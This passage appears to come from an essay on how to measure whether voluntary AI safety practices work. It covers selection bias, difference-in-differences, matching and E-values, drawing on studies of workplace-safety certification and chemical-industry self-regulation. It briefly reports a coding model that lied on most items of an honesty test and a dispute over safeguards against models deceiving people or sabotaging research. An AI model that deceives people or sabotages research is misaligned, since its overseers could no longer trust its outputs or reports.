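The raw gaps are too similar to tell from them which practice was in use. The largest gap is for the practice that would do almost nothing for the holdouts.

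A legislature considering a mandate needs to know how the practice would affect non-adopters, because the adopters already have it. A mandate would cost the 52 holdouts 260 a year. It would prevent 0.2 incidents a year and save 20 if the practice works only for careful developers, or prevent 4.8 and save 480 if it works only for careless ones. Even a perfect study of the current adopters would favour the practice that works only for careful developers, although mandating it would cost more than it saves.

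### Adoption on paper

A practice can also seem to work only for careful companies because careless ones never carry it out. In symbolic adoption, a company gets the document or certificate for appearances and keeps working much as before.

Suppose the practice halves the risk for any developer that carries it out, but careless adopters only do the paperwork. The incident rates would be the same as if the practice could not work at careless developers. A law that required only the paperwork would leave the industry's rate at 26% in either case. If inspectors made every developer carry out the practice, the rate would fall to 14% in the first case and stay at 26% in the second. Someone has to look at what adopters actually do to tell which case is true.

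Researchers in Denmark have done this for workplace safety. Companies there can have outside auditors certify their safety management against a standard such as OHSAS 18001. Certification is supposed to prevent injuries through a chain of mediators. The audit uncovers weak procedures, the company improves them, and the better procedures lead to practical measures such as fall protection. Companies also had a good reason to get the certificate for show. At the time of the survey, certified workplaces were exempt from visits by the labour inspectorate, which also displayed a smiley beside their names on its website.

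Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022), in *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, used a survey of 4,202 workplaces to compare 630 certified workplaces with 1,917 uncertified ones, all of which had a safety committee. Representatives of employers and employees answered questions about process, such as how far safety was part of ordinary management, and prevention, such as safety instruction and efforts to reduce physical risks. After adjustment for industry and size, certified workplaces scored 9.3 points higher for process and 7.3 points higher for prevention, on scales from 0 to 100. The two groups hardly differed on risk assessments, which Danish law requires of everyone.

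The researchers then divided the workplaces by whether they scored high or low on each scale, with "low" meaning below the 40th percentile of the uncertified group:

| Process | Prevention | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 69.2% | 44.8% |
| High | Low | 14.8% | 15.3% |
| Low | High | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Low | Low | 6.5% | 24.7% |

About one certified workplace in seven had much process and little prevention. Madsen and colleagues think window dressing probably explains some of these cases, and they are surprised that auditors had passed the 6.5% that did badly on both. But much process with little prevention was just as common among uncertified workplaces, which had no certificate to display. Certification may have moved some workplaces into that group and others out of it, but a single survey cannot show such changes.

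Most certified workplaces reported plenty of prevention, so certification was not generally symbolic, but it may not have caused the prevention. Workplaces that already did a lot for safety may have found the certificate easier to get, in which case the survey measured a confounder, not a mediator. The survey also relied on workplaces' own reports and did not cover accidents, which Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024) later studied using official registers.

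### More for those who already have

Earlier studies of certification disagreed. One found fewer safety violations at certified American manufacturers, while another found that certified Spanish organisations had no better accident rates than uncertified ones. If the effect depends on the company, both could be right. In an industry where 80% of developers were careful, a practice that cut only their risk, from 10% to 5%, would lower the average by 4 percentage points. In an industry with no careful developers, it would have no effect.

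In *Making occupational health and safety management systems 'work'*, Uhrenholdt Madsen, Kirkegaard and colleagues (2020) reviewed 18 empirical papers to find the conditions in which certification succeeds. They used a realist review, a method for explaining why a programme works in one setting and fails in another, rather than for calculating its average effect. They concluded that certification needs particular conditions to succeed, and that organisations should assess whether they would benefit before seeking it.

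In an earlier version of the review, *To Him Who Has, More Will Be Given…* (Madsen, Kirkegaard and colleagues, 2018), the companies that benefited most from certification tended to have similar management systems already, such as those for quality or the environment. They were also used to learning from their mistakes and wanted more than the certificate itself. The reviewers did not expect certification to solve the problems of a company that had nothing to build on.

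This resembles the practice that helps only careful developers, but much of the evidence comes from case studies of certified companies. A well-organised company will find a new system easier to run, and it would probably have had fewer accidents even without the system. The confounding that makes adopters look better than non-adopters can also make some adopters look better than others.

The review also found that bad motives can still lead to good results. Many companies sought the certificate because they thought a company like theirs should have one, and employees who cared about safety then used that ambition to get real changes made. An AI developer that publishes a framework to impress customers could change in the same way if its safety staff can hold the directors to what they signed.

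### Paper compliance at AI developers

The evidence on AI developers is much thinner than the Danish survey, and most of it concerns documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, so companies that have a framework can still differ widely in their practices. Many companies promised only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. A law that required only a framework could therefore produce documents that commit a developer to very little.

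Even a detailed promise may not affect what a company does. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety document, although xAI had committed in its framework to sharing test results. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on such cases, reports that in August 2025 xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

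In other cases, a rule is so unclear that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has adopted it. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes an argument over a coding model that OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research. OpenAI said its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It admitted it had no definitive test for that ability.

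A second dispute involved missing documentation. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published a new framework in May, promising to give each model a risk tier in each of four categories. By mid-September it had released several models without publishing their tiers. OpenAI says it is complying with the law, and it did assess the models under its older framework. In most categories this could be real testing with poor documentation, the reverse of symbolic adoption. The exception is loss of control over AI, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not cover.

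Compliance may also depend on how visible a practice is. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which AI companies had kept their voluntary promises best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting their models from theft. Outsiders can look for a watermark, but they can rarely inspect a company's security. One would expect this pattern if companies adopted practices for show, although security is also expensive and companies have good reason to keep the details secret.

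Written commitments can also change while the practice stays the same. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the company kept all its existing safeguards and promised to publish more about its risks. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. An analyst who measured adoption by the strength of written commitments would record a sharp decline that month, even though the safeguards in place had not changed.

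## Comparing adopters with similar non-adopters over time

An analyst who knows which developers actually carry out a practice must still estimate how they would have fared without it. Matching does this by comparing each adopter with similar non-adopters. Difference-in-differences compares how much adopters change after adoption with how much non-adopters change over the same period. Researchers have used both methods, often together, to evaluate voluntary safety programmes in ordinary workplaces and chemical plants, where they had data on hundreds or thousands of sites.

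### What each method removes

In matching, an analyst compares each adopter with non-adopters that have the same measured traits, such as industry, size and past accidents, and leaves out the other non-adopters. Close matches become scarce when there are many traits. Analysts therefore often estimate a propensity score, the probability that an organisation with certain traits would adopt the practice, and pair adopters with non-adopters that have similar scores.

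Matching balances only what the analyst has measured. For the 100 developers and the useless practice, matching on carefulness itself would shrink the gap in incident rates from 20.2 percentage points to zero. But suppose the analyst has only an auditor's rating, which correctly classifies 80% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones. Among developers rated careful, adopters have an incident rate of 12.3% and non-adopters 32.5%, because three-quarters of those non-adopters are careless developers that the auditor misjudged. Matching on the rating leaves a gap of 17.4 points, averaged over all adopters, so it removes only about a seventh of the selection effect.

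Difference-in-differences uses each group's own past instead:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Suppose a practice takes 4 points off the adopters' risk, while better security software takes 5 points off everyone's:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 17.5% | 8.5% | −9 |
| Non-adopters | 37.7% | 32.7% | −5 |

Subtracting the non-adopters' change (−5) from the adopters' change (−9) gives −4 points, the true effect. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would have put the reduction at 24.2 points, and comparing adopters only with their own past would have put it at 9. Carefulness lowers the adopters' rate by the same amount before and after, so it cancels out without the analyst having to measure it.

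The method assumes that without the practice both groups would have changed by the same amount, which statisticians call parallel trends. In the next example the assumption is false. The practice does nothing, but the adopters had begun hiring safety staff years earlier, and their risk was already falling by 3 points a year while everyone else's fell by 1:

| | Two years before | Year of adoption | Two years after |
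|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 23.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% |
| Non-adopters | 39.7% | 37.7% | 35.7% |

From the year of adoption onwards, the formula gives −6 − (−2) = −4, so the useless practice looks as effective as the one that works. An analyst with older records can catch the error by repeating the calculation for the two years before adoption. The result is again −4, even though the adopters had not yet started the practice. Passing this check is reassuring but not conclusive, since a new chief executive might adopt a practice and change many other things in the same month.

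Parallel trends also depend on whether changes in risk are measured in percentage points or as ratios. If better software cuts everyone's risk by a fifth, adopters go from 17.5% to 14% and non-adopters from 37.7% to 30.2%. Non-adopters improve by more percentage points, so a useless practice appears to add 4 points of risk. A comparison of ratios correctly shows no effect, because both groups have 80% of their former risk. When the groups start far apart, the analyst has to decide whether equal point changes or equal proportional changes are more realistic.

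Matching on a short record can bias a comparison that would otherwise have worked. If the practice is useless and every developer's risk stays constant, difference-in-differences correctly gives zero. But if the analyst keeps only developers with no incident last year, so that both groups start with a clean record, the adopters in this sample have an incident rate of 15.5% the next year and the non-adopters 36.7%. Most of those non-adopters were careless companies that had been lucky for a year. The useless practice therefore appears to prevent about 21 incidents per 100 developers. Matching on several years of records reduces the problem, because luck averages out.

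### One safety standard, two answers

OHSAS 18001, the workplace safety standard behind many of the Danish certificates, requires procedures but sets no limit on injuries. Two 2024 studies examined whether certified workplaces become safer and reached different conclusions.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel's *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (2024) combined American certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), an interview with the chair of the committee behind the standard's successor, gives figures from an earlier version of the study. Each additional case of injury or illness lowered a workplace's odds of adopting the standard within two years by 21%, and each case that led to lost working time lowered them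 by 36%.

The researchers then used matching and difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of certification itself. Certification reduced total injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. According to LRQA, the evidence on the most severe cases was imprecise. The certification companies supplied records of just over 1,300 certifications, but BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* reports that the analysis included roughly 300 certified workplaces. The government surveys only a sample of workplaces each year, which probably explains the difference.

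*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified Danish workplaces with 12,297 matched uncertified ones between 2010 and 2018. Two years before certification, the future adopters already had 14% fewer severe accidents than the matched workplaces (rate ratio 0.86, 95% interval 0.76 to 0.98). Three years after certification, the ratio was 0.85 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.97).

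Dividing the later ratio, 0.85, by the earlier one, 0.86, is the equivalent of difference-in-differences for ratios, and it gives a reduction in severe accidents of about 1%. The later ratio alone would suggest that certification prevents 15% of them. If the two ratios are independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from roughly 18% fewer accidents to 18% more. The Danish data are therefore consistent with a moderate benefit, but a benefit of 20% is unlikely.

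The studies use different outcomes, which may explain part of the disagreement. The American total includes many minor cases, and a management system may prevent sprains more easily than amputations. But Dyreborg and colleagues found no decrease in all reportable accidents either. Certification could also affect reporting, because the American figures come from employers, and an employer proud of its certificate might discourage workers from reporting injuries. In the Danish study, the figures come from an insurance register, where injured workers presumably have a financial reason to report.

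The starting date matters too, because a workplace has to put its system in place before an auditor can certify it. Suppose a workplace with an average accident rate cuts it by 14% while preparing, and the rate then stays at that lower level. An analyst will find the full 14% reduction if the records start before the preparation, and no effect if they start after it. Dyreborg and colleagues accept that either preparation or self-selection could explain the early gap in Denmark. The gap already existed two years before certification, and preparation would have had to start even earlier to cause it, so self-selection seems more likely to explain most of it. In the BSI brochure, Toffel says his team looked back several years from certification, so the team's 20% may include some improvement from preparation.

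Denmark also differs from the United States in what certification replaces. Madsen and colleagues describe how certified Danish workplaces are exempt from routine labour inspections, so the Danish comparison is between certified workplaces without these inspections and uncertified workplaces with them. If inspections prevent accidents, certification could help and still appear to have no effect. Danish law also requires a risk assessment of every workplace, so certification has less to add.

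Finally, Dyreborg and colleagues had about 15 matched workplaces for each certified one, while Toffel describes finding one for each. A larger comparison group reduces random error but not hidden differences. If some of the American comparison workplaces had low injury counts only through luck, their counts would have risen later and made certification look more effective than it was. I can't say how much each of these explanations contributes, but selection occurred in both countries, since certified workplaces were safer than others before they were certified.

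### Safer firms in more dangerous industries

In Spain, selection seemed to work in the opposite direction. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, analysed a government survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 had the certificate. Across 51 sectors, the share of certified firms correlated with the rates of both minor accidents (0.63) and serious ones (0.62). In building, 45% of firms had the certificate and the average firm had 150 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 29% and 18 in public administration and education. The researchers suspect that firms in dangerous industries seek certification to protect their image, and that adoption is often symbolic.

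These correlations are across industries, though, and do not show that the more dangerous firms within an industry sought certification. Certified building firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, while uncertified ones had 186. Across the whole sample the figures were 54 and 62, a difference that chance could explain. Working in dangerous industries raised the certified firms' average, so an analyst who did not match firms by industry would miss much of their advantage over direct competitors.

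But the advantage may not be due to certification. Certified building firms were also larger, and larger firms tended to have fewer minor accidents per employee. The survey covered a single period, so Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues could not check which firms had been safer to begin with, and they call for data that follow firms over time. The death rate was higher at certified firms, at 0.59 per 1,000 employees compared with 0.05 at the others. Most of the difference came from mining and manufacturing, and deaths are so rare that a few firms can determine the average.

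Following firms over time can still leave the answer unclear. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) studied an Ontario programme that began shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. It compared 1,680 participating firms with similar non-participants over 48 months and found only limited evidence of an overall reduction in injuries that led to lost working time. With COVID-19 claims excluded, these injuries fell by 19% in manufacturing and 8% at larger firms relative to the comparison group, but not in construction, health care or small firms. A pandemic can easily violate the parallel-trends assumption, because even two firms of the same size and industry may have had very different outbreaks.

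Firms that progressed through the Ontario programme had a 9% reduction. That figure needs the same caution as the death rates of men who took their placebo pills faithfully, because a firm that keeps going with a voluntary programme probably differs from one that stalls.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is closer to what AI developers have done. An American trade association created it in 1989, after the disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to take part. Its codes contain over 100 management practices, but each company sets its own targets, and in the early years no outsider had to check whether the company met them.

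In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with what its size and type of product would predict. Participants were larger and better known than other firms, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox had predicted that dirtier firms would be more likely to join, since a company with a poor record has more to gain from shared expertise and the protection membership provides.

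Members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also tried fixed effects, which give each firm or plant its own baseline and so remove the influence of any trait that stays constant. With fixed effects, the difference was no longer statistically significant. However, this estimate depends on the companies that joined or left during the period, and the number of participating firms rose only from 130 to 160. The result is weak evidence that membership slowed improvement, and better evidence that it did not speed improvement up much.

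Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in those years. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, a difference-in-differences comparison would make a programme that reduced pollution look useless or harmful, because the programme also changed the companies in the comparison group.

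Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for self-selection by modelling membership separately from pollution. In simplified form, their model is

net benefit of joining = sum of the benefits to each of the company's plants + company factors + hidden factors

pollution at a plant = influence of the plant's and company's traits + d × membership + other hidden factors

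A company joins if the net benefit is at least zero, and d is the programme's effect on pollution. The hidden factors in the two equations may be related. For example, a company that expects trouble reducing its pollution may join to get help or to look green. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore used instruments, which are variables that affect a plant's pollution only by influencing membership. In their example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey makes joining more worthwhile for Dow. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, although the pressure in New Jersey does not directly reduce the Louisiana plant's pollution.

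They applied the model to 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. Without instruments, membership was associated with about 20% more toxic air pollution per employee. With instruments, the estimate fell to 3% to 5% more, with a 95% interval from 2% less to 12% more. Most of the apparent harm was therefore due to selection. They later used a larger sample and estimated that membership raised pollution per employee by about 15%. The size of any harm is therefore uncertain, but they found no benefit in either analysis.

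Their instruments are open to question. One is whether the plant's owner was a member the year before. Prior membership raises an average plant's estimated chance of membership from 1.7% to 91%. If a lasting trait such as carefulness influences membership this year, it probably influenced membership last year too, so this instrument could bring back some of the bias it should remove.

The same researchers reached a more favourable result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. Their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* counts accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, and non-members had 1.12. But when they used a pollution rule as an instrument for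 membership, the researchers estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%. With propensity score matching, they estimated that it prevented 0.66, a reduction of roughly 30%.

The same records make the programme look harmful, moderately useful or extremely useful, depending on the method. The matching estimate is probably a more reliable measure of the size of the effect, although hidden traits could still bias it. The 69% figure implies that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the non-members' actual rate. The 69% figure is also imprecise, since chance would produce a result at least this far from zero about 6% of the time if membership had no effect.

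Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the programme could reduce accidents but not pollution because companies had more reason to prevent accidents. Fewer accidents mean lower liability and insurance costs, and managers can achieve much of the reduction by paying attention. Cutting pollution requires expensive equipment and may earn the company nothing. A voluntary AI safety practice may likewise work best against failures that cost the developer money.

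Outside checks did not produce a clear improvement either. The programme made outside certification mandatory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) used difference-in-differences with 1,136 plants and found that this change had no statistically significant effect on accidents.

### A dozen developers

These studies give AI researchers good reason to collect records from before a developer adopts a practice, and to note when it started preparing. But only about a dozen companies develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Suppose six developers adopt a practice that halves a 28% yearly risk of an incident, six do not, and an analyst has records for the two years before adoption and the two years after. The true effect is 14 percentage points, but the estimate would have a margin of error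 of about plus or minus 48 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this size, the analyst would need about 290 developers.

Severe incidents are rarer still. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 304 accidents to study because their data covered 23,780 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant observed for one year). It would take almost 2,000 years to collect as many observations from twelve AI developers. If each developer has a 1% chance of a disaster in any year, there is a 62% chance that none of them will have one in four years. In that case, their records would be the same whether the practice was perfect or useless. King and Lenox measured emissions instead of accidents partly because accidents are too rare for researchers to learn much about a firm from them.

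An analyst of AI developers could count minor incidents instead, but a practice that prevents minor incidents may not prevent disasters. The American estimates for OHSAS 18001 are clearest for ordinary injuries, and the Danish researchers found no improvement in severe injuries.

AI developers also tend to adopt practices at about the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all introduced safety frameworks within months of one another. If one developer adopts a practice three months before another, the analyst can compare them directly for only those three months. At a yearly risk of 28%, each would average 0.07 incidents in that time. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in other concentrated industries almost every firm joins a self-regulation programme at once, which makes its effects hard to identify. They could study the chemical industry because many companies never joined.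 The leading AI developers without a framework are mostly Chinese, and changes in their home regulations or chip supply could easily break parallel trends with American companies.

Frequent product changes cause a different problem. A chemical plant may make much the same product for a decade, so its past emissions are a fair guide to what it would have emitted later. An AI developer may replace its main model within months. Difference-in-differences can account for the risks of newer models only if those models add the same amount of risk for adopters and non-adopters.

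Such a comparison may overstate the benefit of a practice that a developer adopts after an incident. King and Lenox found that firms with unusually high emissions one year tended to improve faster the next, and they point out that this may be chance, since an accidental release rarely happens two years in a row. A developer that tightens its rules after its worst year will probably do better the next year even if the new rules have no effect.

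Test results would provide more data than incidents. An analyst could give the same safety test to every model each developer released before and after adopting a practice, then compare the change in scores with the change among other developers' models over the same period. But a developer's models resemble one another. If 12 developers have ten models each, and the scores of any two models from the same developer correlate at 0.5, the 120 models provide about as much information on the developers' average score as 22 independent models.

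Companies that build products on other developers' models would be easier to study than frontier developers. They are far more numerous, they need not all adopt a practice at the same time, and their chatbots and agents make small mistakes often enough to measure. Researchers could use matching and difference-in-differences to test whether monitoring an agent's actions or restricting its access to files prevents such mistakes. They could not use these companies to study practices that only frontier developers can adopt, such as cutting off internet access while training a new model.

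## How strong a hidden trait would have to be

Even after matching developers and comparing their changes over time, an analyst may have missed a trait that influences both adoption and incidents. But the analyst can calculate how strong that trait would have to be to explain the whole difference in incident rates between adopters and non-adopters. If it would have to be implausibly strong, the practice probably has some effect. Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues introduced this method in 1959 in response to Fisher's suggestion that a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer.

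### Cornfield's inequality

Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) quotes an example from Cornfield and colleagues in which an imaginary hormone X causes cancer and is more common in smokers. If smoking itself is harmless, the hormone must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

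To see why, let a be the risk of cancer for people with the hormone and b the lower risk for people without it. Let p1 be the share of smokers who have the hormone and p0 the share of non-smokers who do. Since smoking has no effect in this story,

smokers' risk = b + p1 × (a − b)

non-smokers' risk = b + p0 × (a − b)

If b were zero, the ratio of the two risks would be p1/p0. A positive b adds the same amount to both risks, which brings their ratio closer to 1, so the ratio cannot be larger than p1/p0.

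Even if every smoker had the hormone, no more than 11% of non-smokers could have it. Heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers (Zwahlen, 2009, *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*). For the hormone to explain that ratio, more than 98% of non-smokers would have to lack it.

The hormone must also raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold. The ratio is largest, at a/b, when all smokers and no non-smokers have the hormone. Poole points out in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* that many writers credit Cornfield and colleagues with this condition too, although other researchers proved it later.

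Schield contrasts the ninefold requirement with the roughly twofold difference in Fisher's twin data. The comparison is loose because those data do not show how common any cancer gene is among smokers. The argument rested on both the inequality and the lack of any known hormone or gene that would fit. None "has been found or suggested", Cornfield and colleagues wrote in the summary that Schield reproduces.

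### The E-value

A trait that only just meets both conditions is still too weak. If it raised the risk ninefold and occurred in 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, smokers would have only 4.6 times the risk of non-smokers. To find out how strong the trait must be, let x be how many times as common it is among smokers and y how many times it multiplies the risk. For given x and y, the ratio is largest when every smoker has the trait. A share 1/x of non-smokers then has it too, so

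largest possible ratio = y / (1 + (y − 1)/x) = xy / (x + y − 1)

*Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) uses a general version of this formula that allows for any number of hidden traits. In one of its examples, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk. The study had not adjusted for whether the mothers smoked. If smoking multiplied the risk of death by four and were twice as common among mothers who did not breastfeed, it could inflate the ratio by a factor of at most 4 × 2 / (4 + 2 − 1) = 1.6. That would still leave a ratio of at least 2.4.

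Analysts often have no idea what values to choose for x and y. VanderWeele and Ding therefore propose reporting the value the two would need if they were equal. With RR for the observed ratio and E for this common value, E²/(2E − 1) = RR, and the solution is

E = RR + sqrt(RR × (RR − 1))

They call this the E-value. If the ratio is below 1, the analyst first takes its reciprocal. The ninefold risk of smokers has an E-value of 17.5, so to explain it fully, a hidden trait would have to be 17.5 times as common among smokers and multiply the risk by 17.5. A trait weaker in one respect would have to be stronger in the other.

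### How strong is carefulness?

For the 100 developers, carelessness is easier to use as the hidden trait because it raises the risk. When the practice is useless, non-adopters have 2.15 times the incident rate of adopters, and the E-value is about 3.7. Carelessness multiplies a developer's risk by 4, and it is 3.7 times as common among non-adopters (92%) as among adopters (25%). A trait this strong can produce a ratio of up to 2.21, which is just enough to explain the 2.15.

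If the practice cuts every developer's risk by a quarter, the observed ratio rises to 2.87. Dividing that by 2.21 leaves 1.30, so the practice must reduce risk by at least 23%. An analyst who knew how strong carelessness was could come close to the true figure of 25% without knowing which developers were careless. Auditing a sample of companies might give a rough estimate of that strength.

VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating the E-value for whichever end of the confidence interval is closer to 1. With one year of data on the 100 developers and the useless practice, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.06 to 4.4. The lower end has an E-value of only 1.3, so a weak hidden trait combined with chance could explain the whole difference.

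The next table compares the developers with some medical cases. Two of its ratios come from heart trials in which some men took their placebo pills less regularly than others.

| Comparison | Ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, heavy smokers and non-smokers | 60 | 119 |
| Lung cancer, all smokers and non-smokers | 9 | 17.5 |
| Deaths in the aspirin trial, poor and good placebo takers | 4.3 | 8.1 |
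| Infant deaths from respiratory infection, formula and breast milk | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| Incidents, non-adopters and adopters of the useless practice | 2.15 | 3.7 |
| Deaths in the Coronary Drug Project, poor and good placebo takers | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Childhood leukaemia, less and more breastfeeding | 1.25 | 1.8 |

VanderWeele and Ding consider the evidence on respiratory infections reasonably strong, because hidden traits that double or triple both the treatment and the outcome are uncommon in medicine. Yet the E-value for the aspirin trial's placebo group is even higher, and nobody thinks the placebo kept those men alive. Many of them may have stopped taking their pills because they were seriously ill, which would affect survival much more than a cautious personality. AI developers could show the same pattern if companies in financial trouble stopped testing their models and also had more incidents.

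A ninefold difference between adopters and non-adopters would still be hard to explain by a hidden trait. For carelessness to account for all of it, no more than 11% of the adopters could be careless, even if all the non-adopters were. A twofold difference is much weaker evidence. Fisher could not identify a gene that was strong enough, but carefulness is an obvious and plausible hidden trait for AI developers.

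That does not make every twofold difference spurious. In a commentary that Schield quotes, the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke warns against dismissing small ratios just because confounders are easy to imagine. He thinks small ratios call for more evidence, including evidence about mechanisms. A company that can show how its safeguard blocked particular attacks has some evidence about mechanisms.

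### Criticisms of the E-value

The E-value depends only on the observed ratio, so two studies with the same ratio get the same E-value even if one adjusted for far more traits. Kaufman (2020) calls it a sensitivity analysis "dumbed down to a single number". Some critics fear it makes researchers overconfident, because dozens of weak hidden traits may together have a very strong influence. Others fear it makes researchers too pessimistic, because adjusting for measured traits also removes part of the influence of any hidden traits related to them.

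Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, argue that both criticisms are right. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether people who had taken certain painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis. They assumed, for the exercise, that 14 measured traits were the only confounders. Adjusting for all 14 lowered the ratio from 1.24 to 1.15, so the confounding was slight. But the traits' combined associations were far stronger than the unadjusted E-value of 1.79. The most unevenly distributed combination of traits was at least 9.9 times as common among painkiller users as among non-users, and people with the riskiest combination had 261 times the risk of those with the safest.

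Carefulness is a set of traits, and a set of traits can exceed the E-value without explaining the difference in risk between adopters and non-adopters. Suppose that cautious leaders, experienced staff, money and a good culture are independent of one another, and that lacking any one of them multiplies a developer's risk by 1.4 and is 1.4 times as common among non-adopters. Lacking all four then multiplies the risk by 3.8 and is 3.8 times as common among non-adopters. Both figures exceed the E-value of 3.7, but together the four traits could make non-adopters' risk no more than about 1.4 times that of adopters.

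*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends naming the hidden traits that might matter and comparing the E-value with the strength of known traits. For AI developers, an analyst could calculate how strongly company size is related to adoption and to incidents. If size is far too weak to produce the observed ratio, a hidden trait would have to be much stronger than size to produce it.

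Poole's criticism is that Cornfield and colleagues paid too much attention to ratios. Subtracting the two risks in their derivation gives a rule that is just as useful:

difference in risk = (a − b) × (p1 − p0)

For the 100 developers, this is 30% × 67.3%, which equals the gap of 20.2 percentage points. Neither factor can be smaller than the gap, so rare traits are easy to rule out. If only ten of the 100 developers had a dangerous fault, it could not explain the gap even if all ten were non-adopters, because the fault would be only 19.2 points more common among non-adopters.

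The same rule could have helped with heart disease. In one survey, 2.0% of smokers and 0.8% of non-smokers said they very often felt like smashing things for no good reason. Bad temper was 2.6 times as common among smokers, who died of heart disease at 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers. On the ratios alone, bad temper could have been the real cause. But it was only 1.2 percentage points more common among smokers, while their risk of dying of heart disease over 44 months was 1.3 points higher, so it could not have explained the whole difference even if it had killed everyone who had it. Poole suspects that the preference for ratios delayed agreement that smoking causes heart disease, which the US Surgeon General did not state without qualification until 1979.

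Analysts also have to use the right kind of ratio. Many studies report odds ratios, which compare the odds in two groups, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The developers' odds ratio is 2.85, and entering it into the E-value formula would give 5.1 instead of 3.7. *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) derives separate limits for odds ratios so that analysts don't have to convert them.

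None of these calculations corrects for differences in how many users developers have or how many of their own incidents they detect.

### Outcomes the practice cannot affect

An analyst can also look for signs of the hidden trait with a negative control, a comparison in which the practice cannot affect the outcome. If adopters still do better, something else about them must be responsible.

The simplest negative control is to compare safety records from before adoption. Danish workplaces that obtained a safety certificate already had fewer severe accidents two years earlier. For AI developers, the comparison could use security breaches from before September 2023, when Anthropic published the first safety framework. If the companies that later adopted frameworks already had fewer breaches, frameworks could not have caused that difference. However, several of today's developers barely existed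 then.

Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician who doubted that smoking caused cancer, suggested that the studies might have started with unusually healthy non-smokers. As Zwahlen explains, Cornfield and colleagues replied that if this were the only difference between the groups, the death rates of smokers and non-smokers should have moved closer together as the study went on, but the association with lung cancer grew stronger. Analysts could likewise follow AI developers for several years after they adopt a practice. If companies adopt it when they happen to be doing well, their advantage should fade. This test would not detect lasting carefulness, because the advantage it gives would not fade.

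Unrelated outcomes are better suited to that. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* mentions a study in which people who took their medication more faithfully also had fewer car and workplace accidents. The pills are unlikely to have prevented the accidents, so these people probably differed from the others in ways that also affected their health.

An analyst could run a similar test on a biosecurity safeguard, such as a program that blocks questions about making biological weapons, though nobody appears to have done so. The analyst would compare how often adopters and non-adopters leak users' private data, which the safeguard should not affect. If adopters also have fewer leaks, they are probably more careful in general.

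Suppose the safeguard cuts biosecurity incidents by a quarter, and the risks of such incidents are the same as in the earlier examples. The observed ratio of incident rates is then 2.87. An analyst might divide it by the ratio for leaks to remove the influence of carefulness. The result depends on how much carefulness affects leaks:

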